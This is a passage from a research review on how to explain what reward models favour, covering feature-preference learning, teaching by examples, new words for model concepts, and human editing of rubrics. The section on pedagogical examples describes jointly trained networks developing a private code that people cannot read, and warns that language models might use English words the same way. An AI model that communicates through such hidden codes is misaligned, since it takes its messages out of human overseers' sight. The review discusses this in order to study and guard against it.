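| Planning a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Feedback on gradients brought four of the five tasks close to the best possible result. Adding more ranked paths did not help in the same way, because they came from the same source and still contained no lone dogs. But feedback on saliency maps led to much worse results on the dog task than no feedback. The maps showed that dogs mattered without showing whether they raised or lowered the reward. An explanation that leaves out something essential can therefore do harm even when the tester answers every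 question correctly.

Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, and their analysis assumes that the feedback contains no mistakes. Under the rule above, one wrong answer could give the true reward a probability of zero, though they use a softer penalty for neural networks. The tasks also came with a short list of features, so the system never had to name any itself.

For a chatbot, developers could obtain rival rewards by training several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then compare a rubric for each. But a tester who rejects the statement "confident wording raises the score" probably means that confident wording shouldn't raise the score. If the reward model does favour confident wording, the developers should retrain it and keep the statement in the explanation until they have.

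### Saying which features matter

A person who chooses between two options can also give a reason. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use such reasons to learn a reward from fewer comparisons. In their main task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. People say which mushroom is better overall and which has the better colour, shape and so on. Training combines the two kinds of answer:

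$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses, one on whole mushrooms and one on single features. This $\beta$ only sets their relative weight, and 0.5 worked best. The method assumes the total reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards for each feature.

People also describe in words what mattered to their choice, and the method treats everything they leave out as irrelevant. If someone prefers the mushroom with features (0, 1) to the one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the method swaps their values for the second feature and adds a training pair in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination produces 31 extra pairs from a single choice.

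In simulations, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only a few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task that used descriptions people wrote for an earlier study, such as one asking for the longest stop and the fewest stops. GPT-4 turned these descriptions into lists of features.

Peng and colleagues then tested the mushroom task on 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. The full method again learned better rewards from people's answers. Its participants did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration, or take significantly longer, than people who only compared whole mushrooms. But with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. People who compared both mushrooms and features took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, yet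 people who did the same and also wrote descriptions did not, which suggests the data were very noisy.

The participants were also following reward functions that the researchers had given them. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they already know, which is easier than working out why they prefer one chatbot answer to another. Someone might mention an answer's friendly tone without noticing that its length had also swayed them. The method would then create training pairs in which length makes no difference. Peng and colleagues also point out that swapping features is much harder in text, where nobody can exchange the toxicity of two answers without changing their other features.

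The swap could still be a useful test of an explanation. If an answer won because of its tone, it should still win after a developer rewrites both answers to exchange their lengths. The add-and-remove tests that He and colleagues use can show that a stated reason is wrong, while the swap could show that the explanation left out a reason.

### Choosing examples that people can learn from

An explanation can also consist of a few well-chosen examples. To teach someone that a reward model favours length, a developer might show a pair of recipes in which the longer one scored higher. If the longer recipe was also friendlier, the reader can't tell which attribute mattered. Adding a pair of legal answers in which the longer, less friendly one scored higher would show that the model favours length rather than friendliness.

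*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) studied how a neural network could learn to choose examples that teach a concept. A teacher network picks the examples, and a student network guesses the concept from them. When trained together, the two networks developed a private code in which the examples taught the student well but made no sense to people, much as if the teacher showed a giraffe to mean "dog".

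The researchers avoided this by training the networks one after the other. The student first learned the ordinary meaning of each concept from random examples. The researchers then froze the student and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. To teach "red", the teacher picked a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which have only their colour in common. On concepts of this kind, 87% of the teacher's choices shared only the required properties, compared with 36% of random choices and none of the choices from joint training.

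The examples helped people too, though less than they helped the student network. Among 80 participants, those who saw the teacher's examples classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for those who saw random examples. This gain was 17% of the possible improvement. In a harder task, 60 participants had to learn which two line lengths were typical of a concept. The corresponding figures were 18% with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Many participants seem to have assumed that each concept had only one typical length. In the image task, people also gave colour too much importance. The student network didn't have these biases, so teaching it didn't require correcting them.

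Developers could run into the same problem if they trained one language model to explain a reward model and another to predict the reward model's choices from those explanations. Trained together, the two models might learn to use English words as a private code. ARGO is partly protected because its judge stays fixed while the rubric changes. But a fixed judge is a good substitute for a human reader only if it understands the rubric as a person would.

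### New words for a machine's preferences

Sometimes no existing word matches what a reward model prefers. If developers label the preference "helpfulness", readers will assume it means what people mean by helpfulness. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing new words in such cases. A new word reminds readers that the concept may differ from the nearest human one, and gives them a short way to refer to a complicated idea.

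Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language could probably describe any such concept at length. Whether a new word is worth learning then depends on how often the concept comes up. A 12-word description repeated in five criteria takes up 60 words, while a 20-word definition plus five uses of the new word takes up 25. If the concept appears only once, the description is shorter.

They also show how a language model can learn such a word. They add it to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open Google model, and train only the vector that represents it. In one experiment, Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them itself, and the new word came to represent whatever separated the highest-scoring answers from the lowest. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for extremely "good" ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the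 opposite. The "good" version of a tiramisu recipe was effusive, while the "not good" version was a refusal.

The same method could produce a word for what a reward model favours, if the reward model scored the answers instead. The developers could then ask Gemma to explain the word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ask Gemma to explain words trained for known concepts such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. They check each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether Gemma's answers change in the same way.

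Across seven concepts, the trained words produced on average 92% of the intended change in Gemma's answers. Descriptions that a stronger model had condensed from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire produced 83%. Single-word synonyms produced only 39%, even when the researchers used the best one for each concept. Short names can therefore lose most of what a longer description contains.

Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of a larger Google model from 37 sentences to four. In both models, "lack" is evidently associated with brevity, which no reader would have guessed. A rubric containing such words could work well with an LLM judge but leave a human reader uninformed or misled. A new name in an explanation therefore has to be tested on both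 the model and human readers.

### Editing criteria with a language model

Several recent systems let people revise written criteria with help from a language model. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 study of software repairs, developers edited rubrics that a language model had drafted. No draft needed a complete rewrite, but the developers corrected errors or invented claims in nine of them. They also changed the rubrics to accept valid repairs that differed from the expected one.

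People don't always improve a rubric's accuracy, though. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) reports that a rubric developed by a language model from a one-line instruction could outperform one carefully written by people. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), criteria drawn automatically from pairs of answers filled gaps in human-written rubrics, for example by penalising answers that list too many things. *Rubricon* (2026) refines rubrics by checking how the drafts score sample answers. It still recommends that experts review every result, and it says that how best to combine their work with the machine's is an open question.

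*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the loop described above. Its system, Attune, scores a set of records, such as job applications or patient notes, by comparing them with one another and deriving criteria and explicit scoring rules from the comparisons. Users can edit a criterion, change a rule or drag a record to a different score, and Attune then rescores everything. They can also score some records themselves, and Attune tracks how well its scores match theirs.

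Attune was designed in response to problems 12 practitioners had when they could only give instructions in a chat. One asked whether the criteria would ever be complete, and another got different spreads of scores from the same prompt. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then tried Attune. They quickly came to trust the criteria it had derived, but that trust is encouraging only if the criteria were right.

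*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) helps people write rubrics. It grades a draft against a second rubric that describes a good rubric, then suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, participants wrote better rubrics with iRULER than with simpler forms of feedback, according to an LLM judge that the researchers had checked against experts. In *Evalet* (2025), users mark fragments of an answer that a criterion should reward, penalise or ignore, then rerun the evaluation to check whether it matches their marks.

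All these systems help people express their own standards. When a user of Attune changes a rule, the scores change to fit it. To explain a reward model, the rules must instead fit scores that are already fixed. A simple adaptation of Attune's tracking feature would be to fill the validation set with the reward model's scores instead of the user's. Users would then see immediately whether each edit made the rules a more accurate description of the reward model. None of these studies tried this.

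Editors also have to decide how the criteria combine. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied lists of principles derived from human preferences in two ways. Either a language model read the whole list and picked an answer, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. Agreement rose to 78% after the researchers dropped weak principles and had a language model rewrite borderline ones, using examples where those principles had succeeded or failed.

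| Accuracy in predicting human choices | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |

The refinement hardly helped the language model, but it made the majority vote perform almost as well as the model. That matters for explanations because a person can count votes by hand, but nobody can see how a language model weighs one principle against another. But a language model still produced the individual votes, and people might apply the principles differently. Even when two language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 73% of the time.

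### When a plausible edit makes the explanation worse

The main danger of involving people is that they may prefer explanations because they sound sensible. The name of SARM's "ethical considerations" feature sounded respectable but was misleading, because the feature also responded to polite closing lines. An editor might similarly change a draft explanation from "adds points for a closing offer of help" to "adds points for considerate answers". The new version reads better and makes the reward model look better, but it may be false.

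Asking more people whether they approve of the new wording wouldn't solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research to argue that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It adds that support may differ between "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants barely distinguished between two sets of principles when judging the principles one at a time, but clearly preferred one set when they saw both in full. People who approve each edit separately may therefore end up with an explanation they wouldn't have chosen as a whole.

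Agreement between language models is no substitute for agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used five LLM judges to find the parts of a rubric they interpreted differently, then had a language model clarify those parts. The judges agreed with one another more often afterwards, but they did not agree more with people.

The best safeguard is to test every edited description on the reward model. In the example above, a language model that sees only the words "considerate answers" would make some answers more considerate without adding a closing offer. If the reward model didn't score them higher, the editor would have to restore the original wording. The editor's opinion of the reward model wouldn't affect the result. Developers could also keep a separate list of what they want the reward model to favour, where editors could record objections instead of changing the description.

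Such tests need enough data. If an explanation predicts 75% of 400 new pairs correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Suppose an edit changes 40 of those predictions, making 25 right and 15 wrong. Accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but that gain could easily be due to chance. Editors who try dozens of small changes and keep those that seem to help will gradually fit the explanation to those 400 pairs, so they need a fresh set for the final check.

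Testing against the reward model also can't show whether an explanation is clear. An editor may be right to replace an accurate phrase with a slightly less accurate one that readers understand much better. Only an experiment with readers, like those described in the previous section, can show whether they do understand it better.

### Who takes part

The people who design an explanation may know little about the people the reward model affects. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team that developed a chatbot with help from experts in its subject. The experts compared their own judgments with an LLM judge's scores and revised the criteria where the two differed. Later, the developers believed they understood fairly well how the experts would apply the criteria, so they added their own judgments to the evaluation. Even people who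 take part in the design can therefore lose influence once others feel able to judge on their behalf.

A larger and more varied group might help. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how Anthropic gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people for principles to guide a language model. The final list had 75 principles and overlapped by only about half with the company's own list. A model trained on the public list performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed less bias. But it would have applied those principles even to users who disagreed with them.

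Explaining a reward model raises this problem in a milder form, because participants' opinions don't change whether bullet points raise a score. Participants mainly affect which questions the developers ask. Bereaved people might ask how the reward model scores letters of condolence, and disabled users might ask how words that describe them affect the score. Developers might not think to test these cases on their own. A broader group would probably uncover more of a reward model's unwanted preferences, but nobody has yet compared what different groups find.
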